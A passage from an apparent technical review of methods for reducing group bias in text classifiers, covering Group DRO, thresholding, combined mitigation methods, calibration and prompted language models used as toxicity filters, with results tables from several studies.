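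A "group" is again the set of examples that share a label and another feature, such as benign comments that mention an identity. On Civil Comments, the three methods that used group labels in training did not differ significantly. On MultiNLI, Group DRO was more than eight points ahead of every other method.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its training examples have a negation word in the second sentence, so the classifier must mostly learn from other features. Down-sampling all six groups to the size of the smallest, which has 1,521 examples, keeps about 4% of the data, compared with 19% on Civil Comments. Group DRO uses all the data and can limit the extra weight it gives rare groups to what their losses require.

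Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Across these two datasets and two sets of photographs, the best method that used group labels in training had an average worst-group accuracy of 80.5%, against 76.2% for the best one that did not. When the researchers selected models by overall accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the averages fell by 10 to 24 points. An engineer who can get group labels for only a small sample should therefore probably use it for tuning.

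Down-sampling the groups took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 minutes for Group DRO. It also depended less on early stopping and strong regularisation. However, these results concern accuracy on the worst-performing group, which can rise without making the groups' error rates more equal.

### Which source of bias matters most?

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, asked where bias in toxicity classifiers comes from. They fine-tuned BERT and two similar models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, on Civil Comments and considered three possible sources:

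- stereotypes that a model learned before fine-tuning
- differences between groups in the share of comments that are toxic, which they call selection bias
- differences in how many comments mention each group, which they call overamplification bias because training can exaggerate them

They first calculated how closely each source of bias correlated with the classifiers' fairness and concluded that overamplification bias mattered most. For ALBERT, its correlation with the FPR gap was 0.988, compared with 0.984 for selection bias. But each correlation appears to use only three data points, one each for gender, race and religion. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Both measures also rank religion highest and gender lowest, so it is hard to tell from these data which type of bias matters more.

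Their experiments on removing each source are more informative. The table averages their results over the three models and three attributes. "Identity directions" are the parts of a model's vectors that vary with words for gender, race or religion.

| Change | AUC | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.84 | 5.0 |
| Removing identity directions before fine-tuning | 0.84 | 4.4 |
| Adding altered toxic comments to balance the classes within each group | 0.83 | 2.7 |
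| Adding identity-swapped comments | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Removing identity directions after fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.4 |

The smallest gap came with an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. After this change, most of the models flagged either almost everything or almost nothing, so their error rates were nearly equal across groups. A ranking by fairness alone can therefore be badly misleading.

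Identity swapping, a pre-processing method, gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness. The test may favour it, though, because Elsafoury and Katsigiannis balanced the test comments with the same kind of swaps. Swapping also did not improve fairness in every case, and it increased RoBERTa's TPR gap for race from 1.1 to 3.8 points.

They swapped identities in toxic comments as well as benign ones, despite Garg and colleagues' warning that this can produce wrong labels. They argue that the risk is low in Civil Comments because toxic and benign comments about a group share many of their most common words. That is weak support, since you can't tell from a list of common words whether an insult is still an insult after a swap. They tested neither separate thresholds nor a penalty in the loss, so their ranking covers only changes to the data and the vectors.

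### Separate thresholds against other methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that earlier studies often compared thresholds with other methods unfairly. A new method might start from a better base classifier, so its advantage had nothing to do with how it reduced bias. Researchers also usually required thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, but let the competing methods leave a gap.

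Their solution is "unprocessing", which gives a fairness-trained model the group thresholds that make it most accurate, regardless of fairness. Suppose an ordinary toxicity classifier is 86% accurate with a gap of 15 points, and one trained against an adversary is 84% accurate with a gap of 3, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the second's accuracy to only 85%, the ordinary classifier probably has more informative scores, and setting group thresholds should reduce its gap to 3 points while keeping it at least 84% accurate. If unprocessing raises the second's accuracy to 87%, the adversarial training has improved the scores themselves, and that classifier is the better one to set thresholds on.

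Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, to predict outcomes such as income and health insurance coverage. For each test, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. They unprocessed all of them and chose the most accurate on validation data.
3. They set group thresholds on that one model for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.
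4. They compared the resulting trade-off curve with the original 1,000 models on test data.

Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the thresholds matched or beat all the other models in every test. The other models included two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. Exponentiated gradient, one of the in-processing methods that did best without thresholds, took about ten times as long to train as its base model.

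The other approaches can still be useful. On three of the five main census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a pre-processing or in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods' extra computation may help them produce better scores. Thresholds also need group labels at the time of use.

### When thresholds are enough

A theorem that Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016 helps explain the result. If a classifier's scores are the true probabilities of the positive label, given the text and the group, then using a separate threshold for each group, with some random decisions if necessary, is as accurate as any other way of achieving equalized odds. If the scores are only close to the true probabilities, the thresholds are still close to the best possible.

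Any pair of error rates that another classifier can reach is also achievable from the scores. Take all the comments from one group that have a 30% chance of being toxic. The score already uses everything in the text, so nothing else in these comments can help separate the toxic ones from the benign ones. If another classifier flags 40% of them, flagging 40% at random would on average catch the same share of the toxic ones and wrongly flag the same share of the benign ones. Doing this at every score reproduces the other classifier's TPR and FPR using only the score and the group.

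The original theorem is about models trained to minimise squared error. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that the theorem extends to any strictly convex loss, such as cross-entropy. They also give two examples in which correcting a trained classifier fails badly.

Their first example has two clues to the label. Suppose half the labels are positive, the group matches the label 90% of the time, and a feature of the text matches it 80% of the time, equally often in both groups. A classifier trained only for accuracy will ignore the text and follow the group. It will be right 90% of the time, but it will accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Because everyone in a group gets the same decision, post-processing these decisions can equalise the error rates only by deciding at random or giving everyone the same decision, with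 an accuracy of 50%. A classifier that followed the text feature would satisfy equalized odds with 80% accuracy.

The failure disappears if the classifier keeps its probabilities instead of only its decisions.

| | Feature points to a positive label | Feature points to a negative label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of a positive label, first group | 97% | 69% |
| Probability of a positive label, second group | 31% | 3% |

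Setting the threshold at 80% for the first group and 20% for the second makes every decision follow the text feature, which gives the fair classifier with 80% accuracy.

In the second example, the model is too limited to learn the true probabilities. If it can use only one clue, it relies on group membership, so everyone in a group gets the same score. Adjusting thresholds then cannot help, even though the model was trained with squared error. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that engineers generally need to consider fairness during training. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such failures in their data, perhaps because modern methods for tabular data produce scores close to the true probabilities.

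### Do text classifiers meet the condition?

Cruz and Hardt leave text and images to future work. A text classifier's scores may not always be close enough to the true probabilities. BERT, for example, can fit nearly all its training texts and still make many errors on new texts from a small group. An engineer can recalibrate scores that are too extreme, but recalibrating by group does not normally change which of two texts in the same group scores higher, and neither do group thresholds.

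The order of scores within each group therefore matters most. The early version of Perspective's model ranked sentences containing "homosexual" almost perfectly but scored them too high, so a separate threshold could have corrected most of its false alarms. If a classifier often scores harmless tweets in a dialect above abusive ones in the same dialect, changing the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

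Dialect may cause this problem. A classifier that treats African American English as a sign of happiness may score a sad tweet with many features of the dialect higher than a happy tweet with few. Retraining could reduce the classifier's reliance on those features, but changing the threshold cannot.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier is used on data resembling the data on which its scores are accurate. The deliberate skew in Moji breaks that assumption. If annotators have labelled harmless dialect as toxic, the theorem guarantees only the best prediction of those faulty labels.

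An engineer can investigate which approach works best for a particular text classifier by unprocessing it, which means training one classifier normally and another with a fairness method, giving each the group thresholds that make it most accurate, and comparing them on the same validation texts. If the fairness-trained classifier is clearly more accurate, adjusting thresholds on the ordinary one will probably not be enough. Results on text are mixed so far. LinearPost did better than adversarial training on the biographies, but for a toxicity classifier built on PaLM 2, a penalty during training generally worked better than a later correction.

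### Why rankings disagree

When methods are tested on different base classifiers, differences between those classifiers can determine which method does best. In *Dbias*, Raza, Reji and Ding (2022) tested two methods of each kind on news text labelled as biased or unbiased. In-processing did best, followed by pre-processing and then post-processing. But each method had its own base classifier. Before any correction, those for the in-processing methods were 63% and 64% accurate, while those for the post-processing methods were 56% and 58%.

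Raza and colleagues also chose a measure that put post-processing at a disadvantage. They compared how often each method gave positive results to the disadvantaged and advantaged groups, using the ratio between the two rates, where 1 is ideal. Both post-processing methods aim for equal error rates, which can require different rates of positive results. Even so, the better post-processing method had a ratio of 0.829, almost the same as the 0.832 of the better pre-processing method.

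Even the definition of a "gap" can change a result a good deal. In their paper on diverse adversaries, Han and colleagues report a TPR gap of 8.4 points and an FPR gap of 24.7 for the tweets. In *Balancing out Bias*, they report a single gap of 18.5 for the same method with the same accuracy, which is the root mean square of the two gaps. A reader who compared the 8.4 with another method's combined gap would greatly overestimate the advantage of diverse adversaries.

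Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In Han and colleagues' experiments, INLP had an accuracy of 68.5% and a fairness score of 66.2 on the tweets, compared with 73.3% and 85.6 in *fairlib*. Han and colleagues acknowledge that INLP does better with a larger tuning budget. That 19-point gain in fairness is several times the difference between the best and worst methods in the *fairlib* table. Results also vary with the random seed, as Baldini and colleagues found with language models that differed only in their seed.

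Some methods also receive group labels at the time of use, which gives them more information than others. Han and colleagues tested a classifier with one encoder for all tweets and an extra one for each dialect. Without each tweet's dialect label, the classifier gave both dialect encoders equal weight and had a gap of 30.2 points. With the label, the researchers could set the weights separately for each dialect after training, which cut the gap to 7.1 points and raised accuracy from 72.7% to 73.5%. For one dialect, the best setting relied almost entirely on the other dialect's encoder. On the biographies, group labels reduced the gap only from 11.6 to 11.1 points. A ranking that includes methods with and without these labels therefore partly measures the value of the labels, which differed greatly between these two datasets.

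## Can the approaches be combined?

Pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing act at different stages, so an engineer can use all three on one classifier. Changes to the data can weaken a false association between a group and a label. A penalty during training can limit how much the model uses what remains of that association, and new thresholds can then correct the error rates. Shen and colleagues designed *fairlib* so that users can combine its methods. One of their example commands balances the biographies, trains a BERT classifier against an adversary and then applies INLP to the vectors. Combinations often narrow the gap between groups more than a single method does, but the total gain rarely equals the sum of the separate gains, and one method can undo the effect of another.

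### Three methods on sexist tweets

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, ran an early test of combined methods on text. They trained neural networks on 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. Such classifiers can learn to treat the word "woman" as a sign of sexism and flag "You are a good woman". The researchers tried three remedies:

- Debiased word vectors: the network starts from word vectors from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes.
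- Gender swapping: the training data gains copies of tweets with male and female terms exchanged.
- Training on another dataset first: the network learns from 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general, which produced much less gender bias, and then continues on the sexist tweets.

Gender swapping is pre-processing, while the other two methods change the model's starting point for training on the sexist tweets. None of the three is post-processing. In a later summary, Fillies and colleagues list adversarial training as one of the three methods, but Park and colleagues mention it only as an idea for future work.

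They tested the networks on 576 pairs of template sentences that differ only in a gendered term. The table gives results for a GRU, a type of recurrent network. The gaps are differences between the male and female sentences, in percentage points.

| Methods | FPR gap | FNR gap | AUC, template sentences | AUC, real tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 25.4 | 30.1 | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| Debiased vectors | 27.0 | 27.4 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
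| Swapping | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| Other dataset first | 18.1 | 24.1 | 0.761 | 0.874 |
| Debiased vectors and swapping | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| Swapping and other dataset first | 9.5 | 14.1 | 0.768 | 0.862 |
| All three | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Swapping accounted for most of the reduction in both gaps. Debiased vectors hardly helped alone, but they narrowed both gaps further when added to swapping. Training on the other dataset first narrowed the gaps when used alone but widened them when added to swapping, perhaps because the network kept some of what it had learned from tweets without swapped copies.

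Combining debiased vectors with swapping gave the smallest gaps, but the network was then poor at telling abusive template sentences from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.667. Its errors were nearly equal for both genders but still very common. Using all three methods gave larger gaps but raised the AUC to 0.854. In a network with an attention mechanism, which gives some words more weight than others, all three methods together gave the smallest gaps and the highest AUC on the templates. The best combination therefore depended on the network, and each added method slightly lowered the AUC on real tweets.

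The templates also favour swapping, because they test for exactly the kind of difference that swapped copies teach a model to ignore.

### Balanced data with an encoder for each dialect

Han and colleagues found a case where a method was harmful alone but helped in combination. Their classifier has an extra encoder for each dialect and receives the dialect of every tweet, so it can learn directly that one dialect is associated with happy tweets. The table gives its results on Moji with each tweet's own dialect label.

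| Training | Accuracy | Combined TPR and FPR gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.0 |
| Dialect encoders | 64.8% | 65.2 |
| Balanced data | 74.0% | 21.5 |
| Balanced data and dialect encoders | 74.9% | 13.8 |

Balancing removed the link between dialect and mood, so the extra encoders could learn how each dialect expresses happiness rather than how often. On the biographies, adding gender-specific encoders to balanced training narrowed the gap only from 9.7 to 9.2 points.

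Adjusting the weights of the dialect encoders after training worked well for the model trained on unbalanced data but brought no benefit for the one trained on balanced data. A correction that helps on its own can therefore be redundant after an earlier one.

### Evidence from tables

Feldman and Peake (2021), in *End-To-End Bias Mitigation*, tested one method of each kind, alone and in every combination. They used census records rather than text, though papers on hate speech cite their work in support of combining methods. A small neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The pre-processing method edits the features so that they reveal less about a person's sex. The in-processing method is adversarial training, and the post-processing method withholds the model's prediction for some randomly chosen people. The table gives averages over 100 runs. A change of sign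 means the gap reversed direction.

| Methods | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Average of TPR and FPR gaps (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.2% | −28.8 | −18.7 |
| Pre-processing | 83.1% | −30.4 | −20.0 |
| In-processing | 81.2% | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Post-processing | 77.8% | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| Pre- and in-processing | 81.3% | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Pre- and post-processing | 77.8% | 15.5 | 7.3 |
| In- and post-processing | 81.1% | 7.9 | 5.2 |
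| All three | 81.1% | 7.9 | 5.1 |

Feldman and Peake count a model as fair if every gap is below 10 points. Combining all three methods meets this threshold. No single method does, although adversarial training alone misses by only 0.4 points. Adversarial training also accounts for most of the improvement in every combination that passes. Adding the third method to the best pair brings almost no further improvement.

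A much broader study, *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022), tested nine methods and 50 combinations on four tabular datasets. Combining two methods was usually fairer than using one, although the single method was fairer in 44% of comparisons. Combining three was no more likely to be fairer than combining two, and it did worse on accuracy or F1 in 75% of comparisons. With three methods instead of none, the average F1 score fell more for the disadvantaged groups (from 63% to 49%) than for the advantaged ones (from 69% to 61%).

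The choice of methods mattered more than their number. The combination that appeared most often among the ten best used three methods, the last of which changes uncertain decisions in the disadvantaged group's favour. When Ghai and colleagues replaced only that last method with equalized-odds post-processing, the new combination appeared most often among the ten worst. They used default settings throughout, so tuning might have improved some of the poor results.

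### Training and later corrections on toxic comments

The most detailed test on toxicity is *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026). Surana trained three models on 160,000 Civil Comments, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and kept 20,000 comments for tuning and another 20,000 for testing. The first model had ordinary training. The second weighted the comments, with a maximum weight of 50, and was intended to make every combination of identity and label count equally. The third used Group DRO.

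Surana then applied two corrections, temperature scaling and abstention, to all three models. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number, T, chosen on the tuning data. The model becomes less confident if T is above 1 and more confident if T is below 1. For instance, a raw score of 2 means an 88% probability that a comment is toxic, and with T = 2 this becomes 73%. Abstention leaves the least confident decisions to human moderators. Surana also set a separate threshold for each identity, but reports those results only for the ordinary model.

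The table shows results for comments that mention white people, one of the groups with the most errors. The calibration error is the average difference between the scores and the actual share of toxic comments. The calibration gap is a group's calibration error minus the error for comments that mention no identity.

| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BPSN AUC (low if benign mentions score too high) | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
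| BNSP AUC (low if toxic mentions score too low) | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error, no identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Gap in total error rate (points) | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Benign mentions scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Reweighting improved the ranking of benign comments but tripled the calibration gap. Both changes occurred because the scores of benign comments that mention white people moved towards the extremes. Most moved towards 0, which raised the BPSN AUC, but a minority moved close to 1. The score of one remark, that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people, rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Group DRO nearly closed the calibration gap, but mainly by making the scores for all other comments much less accurate.

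Temperature scaling changed nothing, because the best T was 1.0 for all three models. Surana argues that one number cannot correct errors that differ between groups. Group DRO had also raised the scores of most benign comments that mention an identity, and temperature scaling can't lower every score, since it only moves scores towards or away from 50%. It is still surprising that three such different models had exactly the same best T, and the result needs replication. Even with a different T, temperature scaling would never move a score across 50%, so it could not change any decision made at a 50% threshold.

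### Why the separate thresholds barely helped

On the ordinary model, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in total error by only 0.2 points for comments that mention white people, from 19.9 to 19.7. For comments that mention Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Surana attributes this to some benign comments scoring as high as truly toxic ones, so that no threshold can separate them.

The goal of the tuning may matter as much. Surana chose the thresholds to equalise the total error rate, which counts both missed abuse and false alarms. On the website in the earlier example, raising the threshold for comments that mention the group cut their false positive rate from 20% to 5%, the same as for other comments. But their total error rate fell only from 18.5% to 15.5%, compared with 6.5% for other comments, so that gap closed by only a quarter. Website operators who worry about wrongly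 deleted comments would tune to the false positive rate instead, but Surana did not test this.

The groups are also small, with 83 to 566 test comments each. For the 247 comments that mention Muslims, an error rate of about 14% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the apparent worsening could be chance. Surana's confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they don't account for differences between training runs, which Baldini and colleagues found can be large. All the models are versions of DistilBERT, so larger models may behave differently.

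### An inflated measure of calibration

The calibration gaps are also less reliable for small groups. Surana sorted the scores into 15 bins of equal width and compared the average score in each bin with the share of toxic comments. If a bin holds five comments that each have a 30% chance of being toxic, the actual share can be 20% or 40% but never 30%. The bin then shows an error of at least 10 points even though the scores are perfect. In a bin with thousands of comments, such chance differences almost disappear.

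Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and found that this measure, with the same 15 bins, consistently gave large errors for samples of 200. The measure was less biased when the bins held equal numbers of examples. *V-ECE* (2026) also notes that the usual measure is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Surana subtracts the error for 18,217 comments that don't mention an identity from the error for a few hundred that do, so some of each gap would appear even if the model treated all the comments alike.

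The published intervals are consistent with this. For comments that mention Black people, the ordinary model's gap is 0.085, near the bottom of its interval of 0.077 to 0.180. Resampling adds chance variation, which raises the measure. The claim that the ordinary model is miscalibrated for every identity is therefore less certain than it looks. The increase from 0.077 to 0.232 under reweighting is more convincing because both figures come from the same 276 comments.

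### Does abstention work after Group DRO?

Abstention cut the ordinary model's overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75% when the model classified only the 70% of comments it was most confident about. But the gap in error rates for comments that mention white people was still 11.4 points, because the model was confident in many of its errors. After training with Group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more. Surana concludes that Group DRO and abstention do not work together.

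An earlier study, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), found the opposite. It tested abstention on five datasets, including Civil Comments, for which it used BERT. With ordinary training, abstention raised average accuracy but helped the worst-served group less than the others, or even harmed it. After Group DRO, abstention also improved accuracy for the worst-served group, about as much as it would have if correct and incorrect decisions had been withheld without regard to group.

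Poor calibration alone cannot explain Surana's result. Abstention works when a model's more confident decisions are more often right, which can be true even if its scores are badly inflated. The results may differ because the two studies applied Group DRO differently. Jones and colleagues used four groups, based on toxicity and whether a comment mentions Christianity. Surana used many more, some of them tiny, and made the weights change more slowly. Comments without an identity mention still held 83% of the weight, so the training hardly concentrated on the groups it was meant to help. An engineer who wants to combine the two methods should plot each group's error rate against the share of comments decided before relying on either study.

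### The order of the steps

Fillies and colleagues give an example of two text edits that interfere with each other. An engineer first adds copies of comments with the gendered words swapped, then masks all gendered words. "She fixed our fence" gains the copy "He fixed our fence", and masking turns both into "GENDER fixed our fence". The swap has added no information, but comments with gendered words now count double in the training data. If the engineer masks first, no gendered words are left to swap, so masking alone would have been enough in either order.

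Weights have a similar problem if the engineer calculates them too early. On the website, the Kamiran and Calders weights are 0.39 for toxic comments that mention the group and 1.26 for benign ones. Suppose the engineer then adds 1,540 benign texts that mention the group, enough to lower the toxic share of comments mentioning it to the overall 11.8%, and gives them the same weight as the other benign mentions. Together, the two corrections reduce the weighted toxic share to 4% for comments that mention the group, compared with 11.8% for the others. A mention of the group is now a sign that a comment is benign, so the engineer should finish editing and adding text before calculating any weights.

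### Setting thresholds last

Double correction can also happen between training and post-processing. Suppose the base classifier scores comments that mention the group too high, so the website flags them only above a score of 0.7 and flags all other comments above 0.5. The engineer then retrains the model with a fairness penalty, which lowers the score of every comment that mentions the group by 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would now flag the same comments mentioning the group as 0.7 did before. If the engineer keeps the threshold at 0.7, this is equivalent to using 0.9 with the base classifier, and the website misses much more of the abuse aimed at the group.

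Retraining can also make an old threshold too low. With the ordinary model in Surana's experiment, a website that deleted every comment scoring above 0.9 would have wrongly removed 0.5% of benign comments that mention white people. After reweighting, it would have removed 10.4%. Thresholds suit only the scores they were chosen for, so the engineer has to choose them after all the steps that change the scores, including temperature scaling. The limits for abstention depend in turn on the thresholds. With a threshold of 0.7, the uncertain comments are those that score near 0.7, not 0.5.

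Thresholds should be set on texts the model was not trained on. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, first set thresholds for models on tabular data using each model's training records. On a dataset of students' results, this widened a random forest's gap in positive decisions from 0.235 to 0.363. Thresholds set on records held back from training reduced it to 0.007. The random forest had classified every training record correctly, so its scores on those records gave little idea of how it would treat new ones. Text classifiers such as BERT can fit their training data almost as closely. For simpler models that did not memorise their data, setting thresholds on held-back records gave smaller improvements than setting them on training records.

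Narla also found that setting separate thresholds for each group can increase bias when little remains. The gap started below 0.05 in four cases, and the new thresholds widened it in three, though two of those came from the same dataset on farm loans. Engineers may therefore do better to keep one threshold for everyone if their data and training methods have already made the error rates similar.

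To find out, the engineer has to measure the gap before and after setting thresholds, on texts used for neither training nor tuning. This takes a lot of labelled text from small groups. If the website has 700 new benign comments that mention the group and uses half to set the threshold, 350 remain for the final test. A false positive rate of 5% would then have a margin of error of about 2 points, too wide to tell whether a third method has improved on the second by 1 point.

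## What changes when the classifier is a prompted language model?

An engineer can now build a toxicity filter without training a classifier. The website sends each comment to a general-purpose language model, asks whether the comment is toxic and acts on the answer. Pre-processing and in-processing cannot be used here, because the engineer has no task-specific training run whose data or loss they could change. Many language models are also closed, so the engineer cannot access their parameters or vectors.

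### How a prompt becomes a classifier

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", the engineer can turn the probabilities of those two tokens into a toxicity score:

score = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and "No" 60%, with the remaining 10% spread over other tokens. The score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or about 0.33, and the website applies a threshold to it as it would to any other classifier's score.

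*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* compares this method with a classifier trained on embeddings, the vectors inside a model. The researchers used the same prompt but took the vector from the model's last layer instead of its answer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict toxicity from that vector. This classifier has its own training data and loss, so an engineer can use all three approaches on it without changing the language model.

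The options therefore depend on what the model's owner provides.

| What the engineer receives | Ways to reduce bias |
|---|---|
| Vectors and token probabilities | Train a small classifier on the vectors, with balanced data or a fairness penalty; correct its scores |
| Token probabilities only | Correct the scores; train a small fair classifier on the probabilities |
| Only the text of the answer | Reword the prompt; ask again; choose another model; estimate probabilities from repeated answers |

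Rewording the prompt is not pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing, since it changes what the model reads when it is in use.

### How biased are prompted models?

The same study tested PaLM 2 S, a smaller version of Google's 2023 model, on Civil Comments. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if even one rater had marked it so, so a false positive is a flagged comment that no rater found toxic. They divided each group's false positive rate (FPR) by the rate for the corresponding majority group, which for religion was Christians. The ideal ratio is 1.

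| Comments that mention | Prompted | Trained on embeddings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Hindus | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Women | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Asian people | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The prompted classifier wrongly flagged comments about Muslims almost twice as often as comments about Christians, even without training on Civil Comments. Training a logistic regression on embeddings improved toxicity detection overall but widened the largest gaps, possibly because the regression learned associations between groups and toxicity from the labelled comments.

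Prompted models from 2024 also flagged some religious groups much more often than others. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged 20.8% of the Civil Comments texts that mention Christians, 39.8% of those that mention Jews and 43.6% of those that mention Muslims. The order is the same as for PaLM 2's false positives, but these figures include comments that really are toxic, so they do not show how much of the difference is error. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted occupations from *Bias in Bios*. Among people working in healthcare, it classified 30.0% of the women and 2.8% of the men as nurses. Most nurses in the dataset are women, so a perfect classifier would also show a large gap.

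The most recent measurements point to missed abuse rather than false alarms. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from Chinese companies in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The test set was HateCheck, a collection of short statements that includes 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, worded identically for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Wang and Song subtracted the average error rate for the other six groups from each group's own error rate on the same templates. Only the name of the group changes, so the result can't come from one group having harder test sentences.

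All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck, but Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax missed only two statements about women. Hy4 also missed statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often.

Each model had to explain its answers. Hy4's explanation for "I really can't stand women like you" described personal dislike of one individual, but its explanation for the same sentence about trans people described an attack on a group. Of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but recognised for at least one other group, 22 had this kind of contrast. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, so the contrast suggests a cause but doesn't prove it.

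False alarms depended more on which sentences the test contained. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the comparison used the same templates for every group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people were sentences in which members of the group use a slur about themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. A moderator would still want to fix those errors, since they silence the people the filter is supposed to protect.

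We can't tell from these results whether the religious gaps in PaLM 2 have disappeared, because HateCheck's seven groups include Muslims but not Christians or Jews, and its sentences are templates rather than real comments.

### Asking the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. The PaLM 2 researchers tried three increasingly specific instructions. The first asked the model to be as fair as possible, the second asked it to be fair towards comments about religious groups, and the third named the group, such as Jewish people.

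None of the instructions worked well. With the prompted classifier, each instruction either raised the AUC but left the FPR ratio high, or lowered both. Comments about Muslims and Jews still had false positive rates about 40% higher than comments about Christians. The instructions helped somewhat with the embedding classifier, but less than a fairness penalty or a later correction.

Part of the difficulty is that a false positive rate is calculated over many comments, while the model scores each one separately. Even when instructed to be fair, it can't tell whether its score for one comment is too high or too low compared with its scores for others. An instruction also has no equivalent of λ, which sets the penalty strength during in-processing, so an engineer who wants a slightly smaller gap can only try different wording. The researchers tested only a few prompts on one model, and they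 note that larger models might respond better.

Wang and Song tried a more concrete instruction on the 2026 models by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess of missed statements about women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, and DeepSeek's fell from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, so the definition may have helped a little or not at all.

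The definition did clearly affect results for immigrants. It doesn't mention immigration status, and adding it raised Hy4's excess for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 statements that it had caught without the definition, and the reason given in its output was that immigrants were not on the list. An engineer who adds a definition to help one group therefore has to measure the errors for every other group again.

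Engineers can also put labelled examples in the prompt, chosen to balance the groups. According to *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, such prompt-based methods may have inconsistent effects, partly because models are sensitive to wording. When a prompt fails, engineers working with a closed model have little besides trial and error to guide them.

### Correcting a prompted model's scores

A correction applied after the model has answered is easier to control. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* applied Ţifrea and colleagues' learned score correction to the prompted classifier. This brought the groups' false positive rates closer together without badly damaging performance. Changing the strength of the correction's fairness penalty produced a curve of trade-offs between fairness and performance.

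The researchers could not use MinDiff training on the prompted classifier, but it generally worked better than the correction on the embedding classifier. An engineer with access to the embeddings therefore has good reason to train a small classifier on them.

The correction model also needs a vector representing each comment as input. If the language model's own vectors are private, the engineer can use vectors from another source. The researchers used an old, freely available text model trained on Google News, which turns each comment into 128 numbers. For PaLM 2 S, the trade-off curve was only slightly worse than with PaLM's own vectors.

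This made it possible to move the correction from one language model to another. The researchers trained it on the scores of PaLM 2 S, then added it unchanged to the scores of PaLM 2 L, a larger version. It still improved fairness, but it reduced performance more than it had on the original model. A website whose provider replaces a model could keep using the old correction for a while, though it would have to check the error rates immediately. The two models belong to the same family, so the test doesn't show whether a correction would transfer between different companies' models.

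### Asking about the group as well as the label

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) takes a different route for closed models. Its authors use the language model to supply a few probabilities about each text and then train a small fair classifier on those. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model separate questions about the label and the group. For *Bias in Bios*, one prompt asks for the person's occupation and another for their sex. For Civil Comments, one prompt asks whether the comment is toxic and five ask whether it mentions a particular religion.
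2. Collect the probabilities of the possible answers and combine them into a probability for each pairing of label and group.
3. Use labelled examples to calibrate these probabilities, then train the fair classifier on them.

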